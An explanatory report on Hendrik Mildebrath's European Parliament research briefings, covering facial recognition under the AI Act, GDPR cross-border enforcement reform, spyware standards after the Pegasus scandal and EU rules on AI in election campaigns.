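# Hendrik Mildebrath's European Parliament briefings and the EU's rules on AI

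## Who is Hendrik Mildebrath, and what has he written for the European Parliament?

Hendrik Mildebrath is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the European Parliament's in-house research department. He writes background papers for Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), mainly on data protection and surveillance. He writes most often about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, and especially about the trouble national regulators have had enforcing it across borders.

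Mildebrath has co-written one paper mainly about AI. *Regulating facial recognition in the EU* (Madiega and Mildebrath, 2021) examines how the AI Act, then a five-month-old draft, would treat facial recognition systems. He was also the sole author of a May 2024 briefing on electronic voting and campaign technology, which touches on AI. His colleagues wrote the EPRS briefings on the AI Liability Directive (a 2022 proposal on compensation for harm from AI, which the European Commission has since withdrawn), the Cyber Resilience Act (security rules for digital products) and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

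Mildebrath trained as a lawyer. The main account of his earlier career is *Hendrik Mildebrath*, a profile on the website of LSTS, a research group on law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he was an affiliated researcher. At the time he worked for Legal OS, a legal technology start-up, on products that used legal ontologies (structured models of legal concepts and their relationships). He was also pursuing a doctorate in law at the European University Viadrina in Germany, though it is unclear whether he finished it. Before that he had worked for four years for Stephan Breidenbach, a professor and legal technology pioneer, and had completed a placement at Duane Morris Vietnam and a traineeship at the European Commission. The profile lists his interests as the data economy, smart contracts, autonomous drones and the Internet of things. It is undated and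 does not mention the Parliament, where he was publishing by January 2021, so it probably describes his career before EPRS.

### The research service and its papers

The Parliament created the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) on 1 November 2013 out of several existing support services. According to its *About* page, EPRS works for individual MEPs, for committees and for the Parliament as a whole, and aims to provide "independent, objective and authoritative information". Mildebrath belongs to the Members' Research Service, the directorate that supplies every MEP with analysis of EU policy. Another directorate assesses the likely effects of new laws and evaluates old ones, a third runs the library, and the fourth manages resources. By its own count, EPRS produces nearly 1,000 publications a year.

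The papers come in fixed formats. An At a Glance note fills two pages. *Second report on the application of the GDPR* (Mildebrath and Faucheux, 2024) is one, and it condenses a Commission report on how the regulation was working. A briefing is longer and opens with a summary. An in-depth analysis is closer to a short book, with an executive summary, a table of contents and an ISBN. *Artificial intelligence at EU borders* (Dumbrava, 2021), an in-depth analysis by a colleague, has more than 30 pages, and EPRS had it translated into German and French. It came out two months before the facial recognition paper, which is also an in-depth analysis. Mildebrath has also written a study, another format EPRS publishes.

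Each "EU Legislation in Progress" briefing follows a single proposed law, and EPRS reissues it "at key stages in the legislative procedure" (*Newly proposed GDPR procedural rules*, 2024), so it matters which edition is cited. Mildebrath published the first edition of his briefing, *Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases*, in January 2024. He wrote in its overview that MEPs and campaigners had pressed for better enforcement since 2018, "but little has changed". By December he had published the third edition under a new title, *Newly proposed GDPR procedural rules*. It added the positions that Parliament and Council had since adopted, and its summary no longer included the remark that little had changed.

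EPRS analysts also maintain the Legislative Train Schedule, an online tracker with an entry for each proposal. Mildebrath signed the entry on the same GDPR rules, the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. Such entries grow over time, so this one still describes the trilogues (the final negotiations) as "ongoing" halfway down, although its last lines record the finished law.

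EPRS papers carry a standard disclaimer, worded identically in Dumbrava's 2021 analysis and in Mildebrath and Faucheux's 2024 note. According to the disclaimer, the document is background material for the Members and staff of the Parliament, its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)", and no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament. An MEP who quotes a briefing in debate is therefore quoting an analyst, whose view may well differ from how the Parliament voted.

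### How an EU law is made, and how the AI Act sorts systems

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and need the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The GDPR rules that Mildebrath tracked followed this usual process. The Commission proposed them on 4 July 2023. The Parliament gave the proposal to its civil liberties committee, with Sergey Lagodinsky as rapporteur, the MEP responsible for guiding a text through the Parliament. The Parliament voted on its position on 10 April 2024, and the Council agreed its own on 18 June. After the European elections, Markéta Gregorová took over as rapporteur for the trilogue, in which the Parliament and the Council negotiate a common text with the Commission taking part. They reached a provisional deal on 16 June 2025. The Parliament approved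 it on 21 October, according to MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*, and the Council on 17 November, according to PwC Deutschland's *Council adopts regulation to speed up cross-border data protection complaints* (2025). The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 December 2025, nearly two and a half years after the proposal. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive, such as the one proposed on AI liability, requires each state to pass its own law.

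The AI Act is also a regulation. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. These bans have applied since February 2025 and carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out. The next tier is high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company may sell such a system only if the system meets set requirements and passes a conformity assessment, which checks that it does. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties, under which people must know that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no new obligations, and general-purpose models have a separate set of rules. One technology can fall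 into more than one tier. Lawmakers considered a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, but *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* describes the outcome as a partial ban with many broad exceptions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that the Parliament approved in June 2026, postpones the high-risk rules but keeps the tiers. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU Digital Omnibus package*, judged that the Commission's proposal left the core risk-based structure unchanged.

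### His publications

Mildebrath's earliest known EPRS papers concern Brexit. He co-wrote an overview of the EU-UK trade agreement with eight others, then wrote alone on whether personal data could keep flowing to British companies. He then wrote about data transfers in general and, with Madiega, about facial recognition. He spent most of 2022 on surveillance. *Europe's PegasusGate* (Mildebrath, 2022) examines governments' use of commercial spyware against journalists and politicians, and *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal* (Mildebrath, 2024) follows up the Parliament's own inquiry.

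In 2024, Mildebrath wrote three briefings on the GDPR enforcement proposal. The Legislation in Progress briefing reported the positions of everyone involved. In an April analysis, Mildebrath (2024) argued that the proposal was detailed and innovative but that more could be done to secure strong and timely enforcement. In a companion piece from the same month, Mildebrath (2024) set out the proposed procedure in tables because its phases were hard to follow in prose. Sofija Voronova wrote the data protection overview in 2020, EPRS updated it in 2023, and Mildebrath (2025) is the named author of the January 2025 edition, *Understanding EU data protection policy*.

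| Date | Title | Format | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* | In-depth analysis | Mildebrath with Carmen-Cristina Cîrlig, Alessandro D'Alfonso, Issam Hallak, Frederik Scholaert, Jaan Soone, Carla Stamegna, Jana Titievskaia and Alex Benjamin Wilson |
| February 2021 | *Complementary executive capacity* | Briefing | Mildebrath with Rafał Mańko |
| April 2021 | *EU-UK private-sector data flows after Brexit* | In-depth analysis | Mildebrath |
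| May 2021 | *International transfers of personal data* | At a Glance | Mildebrath |
| September 2021 | *Regulating facial recognition in the EU* | In-depth analysis | Madiega and Mildebrath |
| July 2022 | *Europe's PegasusGate* | Study | Mildebrath |
| December 2022 | *EncroChat's path to Europe's highest courts* | At a Glance | Mildebrath |
| December 2022 | *Unpacking 'commercial surveillance'* | Briefing | Mildebrath |
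| January 2024 (third edition December 2024) | *Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases*, later *Newly proposed GDPR procedural rules* | EU Legislation in Progress briefing | Mildebrath |
| April 2024 | *An analysis of the newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement...* | Briefing | Mildebrath |
| April 2024 | *A visual presentation of the newly proposed rules...* | Briefing | Mildebrath |
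| May 2024 | *'Europeanising' the electoral ballot* | Briefing | Mildebrath with Kamil Baranik, Micaela Del Monte and Silvia Kotanidis |
| May 2024 | *The arrival of e-voting and campaign technologies in Europe* | Briefing | Mildebrath |
| October 2024 | *Second report on the application of the GDPR* | At a Glance | Mildebrath and Faucheux |
| November 2024 | *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal* | Briefing | Mildebrath |
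| January 2025 | *Understanding EU data protection policy* | Briefing (first written by Voronova, 2020) | Mildebrath |
| To December 2025 | *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the GDPR* | Legislative Train entry | Mildebrath |

The list is probably incomplete. Ten of the entries come from European Sources Online, a Cardiff-based catalogue of writing on the EU. The catalogue has nothing by him on AI regulation, but that proves little, since it also lacks the facial recognition analysis and both spyware papers. Its earliest entry for him is from January 2021, which does not establish when he joined EPRS. Other people signed the AI liability and cyber resilience briefings, which is better evidence that he did not write them.

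His subject, data protection, has lately overlapped more with AI regulation. The European Parliament's *Understanding EU data protection policy* (2026), the next edition of the overview, mentions a proposed "digital omnibus regulation" that would ease some data protection requirements, partly to help AI development. His colleague Polona Car wrote the tracker entry on that proposal, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, for the Members' Research Service.

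### The spyware papers

Mildebrath's two spyware papers are his most sustained work on surveillance apart from the facial recognition analysis, though they are not about AI. Pegasus, spyware made by the NSO Group, breaks into a mobile phone and extracts messages, passwords, locations and recordings from its camera and microphone. In 2021 a group of media organisations and researchers revealed that governments, including some in the EU, had used it against critics. In the 2022 study, Mildebrath considered possible responses. The EU could make human rights checks part of public procurement, or keep unlawfully obtained evidence out of court so that the spying defeats its own purpose. It could also regulate the spyware industry, taking care not to drive it underground.

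By November 2024 the Parliament had recommended standards of its own, and Mildebrath compared national laws with them. The standards included a judge's approval before each use of spyware, notice to the target afterwards, and a marker in the software to show an oversight body which authority had deployed it. They go further than anything the European courts have so far required. But they cover only law enforcement, because national security is in principle a matter for the member states, so a government can avoid them by calling the surveillance of an opponent a security matter. Mildebrath thought this gap was narrower than it looks, because the EU's Court of Justice can "arguably" review the abuse when authorities repeatedly rely on security provisions to watch opposition figures or journalists. Victims cannot take the authorities to that court themselves, however, and depend on the Commission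 to bring a case or on a national court to refer one.

For example, Greece's 2022 law requires a panel of judges to approve the interception of communications in criminal investigations, as the Parliament wanted. For national security, approval from two prosecutors is enough, and the Greek communications privacy authority doubted that this was constitutional. People under surveillance can learn of it three years after it ends, but only if they ask. Mildebrath objected that people who do not know of the surveillance will rarely think to ask.

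## What did he and Tambiama Madiega tell MEPs about facial recognition?

Madiega and Mildebrath told MEPs that facial recognition has benefits for public safety but threatens privacy and equal treatment, and that existing EU law left the limits on its use unclear. In the published summary of their September 2021 analysis, they explained how the draft AI Act would treat each use of the technology and reported critics' objections. Some critics wanted an outright ban, but Madiega and Mildebrath did not call for one. The final Act is stricter than the draft on several points they raised, especially the sorting of people by their faces.

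### How facial recognition works and errs

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, measures its features and extracts them for comparison with other faces, as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) explains in *Facial recognition technology* (2019). The measurements form a template, in effect a list of numbers. The system scores how alike two templates are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold that the operator has set. A low threshold finds more of the people the operator is looking for but also flags more strangers.

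Madiega and Mildebrath distinguished three uses of facial recognition. Verification compares one face with one template, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport photo. Identification compares one face with many templates in a database to find out who the person is. Categorisation sorts people by traits such as age, sex or ethnic origin, without necessarily establishing who they are. The most disputed use is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police can do this live, with cameras in the street, or later, with recordings.

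Even a small error rate matters when a system scans a crowd. Suppose, using invented figures, that cameras at a railway station scan 100,000 faces and that 10 of those people are on a police watch list. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts and 99,990 × 0.001, or about 100, false ones. Only about 8% of the alerts are right, because wanted people are so rare in the crowd. Even if the false alarm rate were ten times lower, there would be about 10 false alerts for every 9 true ones.

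MEPs made the same point in *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), a resolution the European Parliament adopted three weeks after the EPRS paper. They noted that routine use of an algorithm with a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) gives an accuracy of about 19% for police pilots in London, presumably the share of alerts that were correct. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that campaigns for a full ban.

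### Benefits, risks and the law already in force

The summary mentions the benefits for public safety and security only in general terms. The Parliament's resolution gives the examples of police using facial recognition to search databases of suspects and to identify victims of human trafficking or child sexual abuse.

Madiega and Mildebrath set these benefits against the technology's pervasiveness, intrusiveness and susceptibility to error. A camera used to find one suspect has to scan everyone who walks past, which affects the privacy and data protection rights of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Errors also raise the problem of discrimination because, according to the resolution, many identification technologies disproportionately misidentify women, children, older people and members of some ethnic communities. Better software could reduce the errors, but it would not remove the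 concern about privacy, because even a system that made no mistakes could recognise everyone in the street.

EU law was not silent on any of this. Madiega and Mildebrath described the existing rules as strict and listed four sources:

- The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data and equal treatment.
- The GDPR allows companies and most public bodies to process biometric data for identification only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent.
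- The Law Enforcement Directive is the counterpart of the GDPR for the police. It allows them to process such data only where this is strictly necessary, with safeguards, and where EU or national law authorises it.
- Non-discrimination law applies if a system treats some groups worse than others.

In practice, facial recognition has been easier to authorise for law enforcement than for other purposes, such as a company's own interests, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal commentary on the proposal.

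Various actors doubted that these rules were effective enough. Madiega and Mildebrath added that courts might try to close the gaps by reading the law broadly, but that "legal uncertainties and complexities would remain". This is probably because, under the Law Enforcement Directive, a police force judges for itself whether a search is "strictly necessary", and a court can correct it only once someone has brought a case, often long after the search. The same month, for example, Biometric Update's *Proposed facial recognition ban in EU doesn’t go far enough* reported that Finland's data protection ombudsman had reprimanded the National Bureau of Investigation for illegally using Clearview AI, a commercial face-matching service. The reprimand came only after officers investigating child exploitation had used the service for a month. Staff had heard about it at a meeting hosted by Europol, the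 EU's police agency.

### What the draft AI Act proposed

The draft Act would have added new rules on top of these laws, and Madiega and Mildebrath sorted them by use. The strictest covered live facial recognition by the police in publicly accessible places. The draft banned it, but each member state could choose to authorise it for important public security reasons, subject to approval by a judge or an administrative authority in each case. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the permitted purposes:

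- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or prosecuting someone suspected of a crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and allows a European Arrest Warrant

The draft would have kept other identification legal. Madiega and Mildebrath gave border control, market places, public transport and even schools as examples of where it could be used, if the system passed a conformity assessment and met some safety requirements before going on sale. They reported that the draft classed categorisation as "low-risk", with only limited transparency and information duties.

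### The critics, and the case for police use

Madiega and Mildebrath reported that stakeholders, researchers and regulators broadly agreed that facial recognition needed regulating, but that some critics objected to the draft's approach. These critics questioned the line between high-risk and low-risk biometric systems. Their concern is understandable, because software that guesses a person's ethnic origin can harm that person without identifying them.

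Critics also warned that the draft would lead to standardisation and self-regulation without proper public oversight. Under the Act, as under EU product safety law, a company that applies recognised technical standards is presumed to comply with the law, so much depends on the private bodies that write those standards. Another complaint was that each member state could decide how far to use the exceptions for the police.

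Some critics, including the EU's own data protection authorities, wanted stricter rules across the board or an outright ban. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, called for a ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other features in public, whether live or not. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, argued for a general ban on facial recognition in public places because of the risk of errors, hacking and abuse by governments and companies. According to Biometric Update, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, distanced himself from those who wanted to ban AI itself.

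The argument for police use is that the technology might help solve crimes. FRA's project page, *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*, accepts that it could support the fight against terrorism and other serious crime, while listing the rights it puts at risk. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the criminal law journal *eucrim*, goes further and calls the Parliament's approach to law enforcement flawed. Written during the final negotiations on the Act, it stresses that terrorists and criminals can exploit AI too.

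The crowd example weakens this case less than it might seem to, because officers can check an alert before acting on it. When they are searching for an abducted child, a hundred false alerts may be acceptable. False alerts are much harder to justify from a permanent network of cameras looking for minor offenders, which would scan as many people for a much smaller benefit from each correct alert. The argument is therefore strongest for brief searches with a narrow purpose, which are roughly what the draft's exceptions were meant to cover.

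### Parliament's resolution of October 2021

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on AI and policing on 6 October 2021, by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The civil liberties committee had published the underlying report in July, so the EPRS paper is unlikely to have influenced that report, but MEPs had time to read the paper before they voted.

Parliament's resolution asks for a moratorium on facial recognition in general, although the law firm Covington described the vote as a ban in *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* (2021), on its blog Inside Privacy. Under the moratorium, police should not use the technology to identify people until the technical standards fully respect fundamental rights, the results are free of bias, the law provides strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and there is evidence that the technology is necessary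 and proportionate. There is an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium goes well beyond the draft Act because it covers searches of recordings as well as live cameras.

Elsewhere in the text, MEPs did call for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of other human features in public, such as gait and voice. They also called for bans on police use of private databases such as Clearview's and on any biometric processing by law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public places. Some members of the centre-right European People's Party tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but MEPs rejected their amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

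The resolution had no legal force, but Parliament took an equally firm line on the Act itself. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a negotiating position that included a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported. The provisional deal of December 2023 departed from Parliament's position, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, and Parliament did not get the full ban.

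### From the draft to the final Act

| Use | Draft, April 2021 | Parliament's resolution, October 2021 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Ban, with exceptions | Moratorium, except for identifying victims | Ban, with revised exceptions and more safeguards |
| Later identification by police | Legal after a conformity assessment | Same moratorium | Legal, but high-risk and usually subject to authorisation |
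| Emotion recognition | Mainly a duty to inform people | Doubts about its scientific validity | Ban at work and in education, high-risk elsewhere |
| Categorisation | Duty to inform people | No specific demand | Ban for certain sensitive traits, with exceptions |
| Face databases | No specific ban | No police use of private databases | Ban on building them by untargeted scraping |

The final exceptions for live police use are narrower than the draft's in some ways and wider in others. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A suspect's offence must now appear on a fixed list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, instead of three. Police may search for victims of only three kinds of crime (abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation), but they may look for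 any missing person. A terrorist threat no longer has to be imminent if it is "genuine and foreseeable". This gives the police a good deal of discretion, because it is easier to foresee an attack than to show that one is about to happen.

Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data. They may not take a decision that harms someone based solely on the system's output.

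The conditions for searching recordings are looser. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) gives police up to 48 hours to request authorisation when they search for a suspect or a convicted person. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person are illegal. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) treats the distinction between live and later use as central to the Act. While the Act was still under negotiation, police in 11 EU countries, including France, Germany and Italy, were already searching recordings, and a study expected eight more countries to follow, according to Bertuzzi's *Facial Recognition Technologies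 Already Used In 11 EU Countries And Counting*. Parliament's 2023 position would have allowed police to search recordings of public places only in connection with serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

Critics of the "low-risk" label for biometric categorisation got much of what they wanted. The final Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover gender, disability or health, as EDRi points out, and it exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images, including in police work. Categorisation by other sensitive traits is high-risk. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not ban it in policing or at borders.

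The Act only partly resolves the complaint about self-regulation. Under Article 43, a company that has applied the harmonised standards in full can choose to assess its own biometric identification system. This is less strict than EDRi's reading of the Act, which is that an outside body must check every biometric system.

### The rules in 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the biometric ones. Two days after the bans took effect, the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

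The rules on searching recordings do not apply yet, because the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk chapter to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. A police force that is already using such a system by then, and does not significantly change its design, has until August 2030 to comply. Until the new rules apply, the main limits on these searches are those that Madiega and Mildebrath described in 2021, especially the Law Enforcement Directive. EDRi argued in 2024 that police could not search recordings until their country had updated its law to meet the Act's conditions. That reading goes further than the text of Article 26, which does not itself require a new national law, although the directive does require some legal basis.

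For live use, the Act does require a national law. A government that wants to use the exceptions must specify which of the purposes and offences its police may rely on, and notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting the rules. Governments can also keep the ban in full or pass stricter rules. EDRi said in May 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and that there was political support in Austria and Germany for keeping the exceptions out of national law. But it feared that the exceptions would encourage governments to legalise the practice. Ireland and Denmark are not bound by the ban on live police use or the rules on later searches, because they have opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing.

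National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and anyone can complain to them about an illegal use. Police must notify both that authority and the data protection regulator each time they use a live system, and the Commission must publish annual figures on such use. Some countries have been slow to set up the necessary bodies, and the Digital Omnibus on AI cites delays in national governance as one reason for changing the timetable. The heavy fines for breaking the bans may not deter the police much, since each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined.

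## What do his briefings on data protection and elections say, and where does AI come in?

Mildebrath told MEPs that the GDPR was weakly enforced across borders, and that political parties using new campaign technology already faced several laws and would face stricter ones. AI is a minor topic in these papers. The first edition of his GDPR enforcement briefing does not discuss it, although complaints against AI companies go through the same procedure. His campaign briefing covers it as one of several technologies. By the end of 2025, however, the Commission was citing AI as a reason to loosen the GDPR.

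### The route of a cross-border complaint

Imagine an Austrian who believes that a social network with its EU headquarters in Ireland has misused her data. She complains to the Austrian supervisory authority, her national data protection regulator. The Irish authority leads the case, because the company has its main establishment there. As Mildebrath explained, this "one-stop shop" lets the company deal with a single regulator while she stays in touch with her local one. Her complaint then takes the following route:

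1. The Irish authority investigates and shares relevant information with the Austrian authority and any others affected, known as the authorities concerned.
2. It sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", and if nobody objects, the draft becomes binding.
3. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
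4. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board. The Board has a month, which it can extend, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority.
5. The Irish authority adopts the final decision against the company, with a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the complaint fails, the Austrian authority adopts the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it at home.

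The fixed deadlines start only once a draft exists. Until then, the lead authority has to act "without delay", so a case can stall for years. Mildebrath listed several possible causes. The lead authority may lack staff, or it may deliberately delay a case to defend its own legal views or shield a company. Authorities can avoid deadlines by cooperating informally. A company can also move its main establishment during a case, which transfers the case to a different regulator. If authorities discover only at the draft stage that they disagree, the formal dispute begins after most of the work is done. In an emergency, the Austrian authority can act alone, but only in Austria and for up to three months.

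The Irish regulator denied that it was slow, and reported that by April 2023 it had concluded 75% of the cross-border complaints it led. Campaigners replied that 83% of the cases concluded in 2022 had ended in only a reprimand, and that Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion had taken ten years of proceedings. Both sets of figures can be right, since a regulator can close many cases without changing how companies behave.

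### What each side wanted

The Commission's remedy was to make authorities settle their differences early. The lead authority would send the others a "summary of key issues", they would comment, and the Board would resolve any disagreement about the scope of a complaint-based investigation. In exchange, the other authorities could no longer use a late objection to widen the case or bring in new facts. This would mean fewer late disputes but also fewer checks on the lead authority, which critics most often blamed for delays.

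Mildebrath thought the early exchange would not make up for the power the other authorities lost. He warned that decisions might become less accurate, and noted that the proposal did nothing about regulators' lack of money. The upper house of the German parliament also objected that the proposal set no firm deadlines for lead authorities.

Civil society groups wanted more rights for complainants. The most detailed demands came from noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. It asked for a binding decision within six months, access to the non-confidential documents and wider grounds for objections. Hearings and access to documents take up regulators' time, which makes a six-month deadline harder to meet, so noyb proposed a faster procedure for minor cases, with extra time and borrowed staff for major ones.

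Industry groups wanted a stronger lead authority. The Information Technology Industry Council also wanted people to use a company's own complaints process first, then seek a settlement, and go to a regulator only as a last resort. Companies would gain predictability, but complainants would depend even more on one regulator's willingness to act. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-aligned think tank, relied on a court opinion that stressed the lead authority's dominant role. Mildebrath pointed out that both the adviser who wrote that opinion and the EU's Court of Justice had said in the same case that a lead authority cannot avoid dialogue with the other authorities.

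Parliament's position of April 2024 was closer to the campaigners'. According to *Further specifying procedural rules*, the European Parliament tracker entry that Mildebrath signed, Parliament's position would have let authorities ask the Board for procedural rulings during a case and let complainants go to court when a lead authority missed its deadlines. These powers would have helped to move stalled cases forward, but might also have led to more disputes during them.

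In the third edition of his briefing, Mildebrath wrote that the Council was "largely going in the same direction as Parliament" but staying closer to the Commission's text. The Council's approach included an early resolution procedure and a simpler form of cooperation for easy cases. Regulators would then have more time for difficult cases, but they might close some complaints before examining them properly.

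Some academics blamed the decentralised system itself and wanted an EU agency to handle cases that affected the whole Union. Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, preferred to strengthen the national system, partly because he did not want to reopen the GDPR.

### The law that emerged

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 combines these positions. In ordinary cases the lead authority has 12 months to issue a draft decision, so a complainant may wait well over twice as long as noyb wanted for a final decision. Every complaint must end in a decision that the complainant can contest. The regulation includes the two quicker procedures the Council favoured. It creates an electronic case file for the authorities, whereas Parliament had wanted a joint file open to the parties. According to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*, regulators must apply the same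 admissibility test wherever someone complains, and both sides can respond to preliminary findings.

The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 (Pliauškaitė, 2026, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). But it applies only from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), so the Austrian's complaint would still follow the old procedure today.

EDRi welcomed the deadline and the guaranteed decision, but its *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) criticises the law as a whole. It objects that lead authorities keep too much discretion and that regulators can withhold documents on broad confidentiality grounds. Regulators can also change the scope of a complaint or settle it early, possibly without hearing the complainant. The objection about documents is serious, because a right to contest a decision is much less useful to someone who cannot see the evidence behind it.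 The deadline is still an improvement on "without delay", though an understaffed regulator may struggle to meet it.

EDRi also feared that politicians would use the regulation as a step towards reopening the GDPR. The Commission did propose amending the GDPR four months later. The new procedure did not yet apply, so its results cannot have prompted the proposal.

### Campaign technology and a party's AI advertisement

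In *The arrival of e-voting and campaign technologies in Europe*, Mildebrath (2024) wrote that European parties and election authorities had been slow to adopt new technology, but that this was changing. Authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, France and one district of Portugal had already used electronic voting, and parties in many countries were campaigning with voter data. Experts expected parties to use AI more in their communications. Mildebrath focused on the tools parties use to create and spread content, and on five laws that govern them. Three already applied: the GDPR, the e-Privacy Directive, which protects people's devices and communications, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The political advertising regulation and the AI Act would tighten the rules after the 2024 European elections.

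Suppose that before an election in late 2026, a party asks an AI tool to write an advertisement about rents and choose which users of a social network should see it. The main duties under these laws would be as follows.

| Law | Party | Platform | Toolmaker | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis to use voters' data, and usually explicit consent for data on political opinions | Needs a legal basis for its own use of the data | Must follow the party's instructions and protect any voter data it handles | Applies |
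| e-Privacy Directive | Needs consent for tracking cookies on its website | Needs consent to track users through their devices | Needs consent if its own software tracks people | Applies, through national laws |
| Digital Services Act | Few direct duties | Must label the advertisement and show who paid and why the user sees it; the largest platforms must also assess risks to elections | Few direct duties | Applies |
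| Political advertising regulation | Must declare that the advertisement is political and respect the limits on targeting | Must publish a label and details of the funding and targeting | Must respect the same limits if it helps to select the audience | Applies since October 2025 |
| AI Act | Must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | No special duty just for showing the advertisement | Must make AI output detectable by machines | Applies since August 2026, with a grace period for tools already on the market |

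The party's choice of audience is harder to justify than its text. The party needs each person's explicit and separate consent to target them politically, and it may not profile people using sensitive data such as political views or ethnic background, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. If the tool infers from someone's browsing that she votes for the left, the party cannot use that to target her. The rules have applied since 10 October 2025, according to MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (2025). Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU that autumn, so the party would have to find another platform or rely on unpaid posts.

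The text of an AI-written campaign advertisement may not need a visible AI label. The AI Act makes an exception for text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign whose staff check the advertisement before publishing it can probably rely on that exception, but a realistic fake video of an opponent would need a label. An AI tool designed specifically to influence how people vote may also count as a high-risk system, though the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

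Democracy Reporting International's *Will you spot AI content in the next election campaign?* found that far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most prolific users of AI in the 2024 European elections, and that much of their material carried no label. The AI Act's labelling duty did not apply at the time, so the finding shows that parties did not label much of their material voluntarily, not that the duty fails. Gillibrand and Ganley's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in European Union Elections* also found problems with enforcement and transparency in that campaign. Five laws and several regulators are involved, so the difficulty Mildebrath described for the GDPR could easily recur here.

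### Data protection against other aims

Mildebrath took a wider view in the January 2025 edition of *Understanding EU data protection policy*. Mildebrath named weak enforcement as one challenge for the coming years, along with three conflicts between data protection and other aims:

- New technologies need data, but their makers also have to comply with the law. AI is the obvious case, because developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people.
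- Security services and police want access to data, which can compromise privacy if it goes too far.
- Small and medium-sized firms have to meet duties that large companies can absorb more easily.

The next edition came out in January 2026. The European Parliament's page for it does not name the person who updated it, so it may not be Mildebrath's work. The new edition now describes the first conflict as one between compliance and "competitiveness". On security, it mentions a temporary exception to the e-Privacy Directive for combating online child sexual abuse, a proposal to make such rules permanent, and signs that the Commission was preparing a law on data retention.

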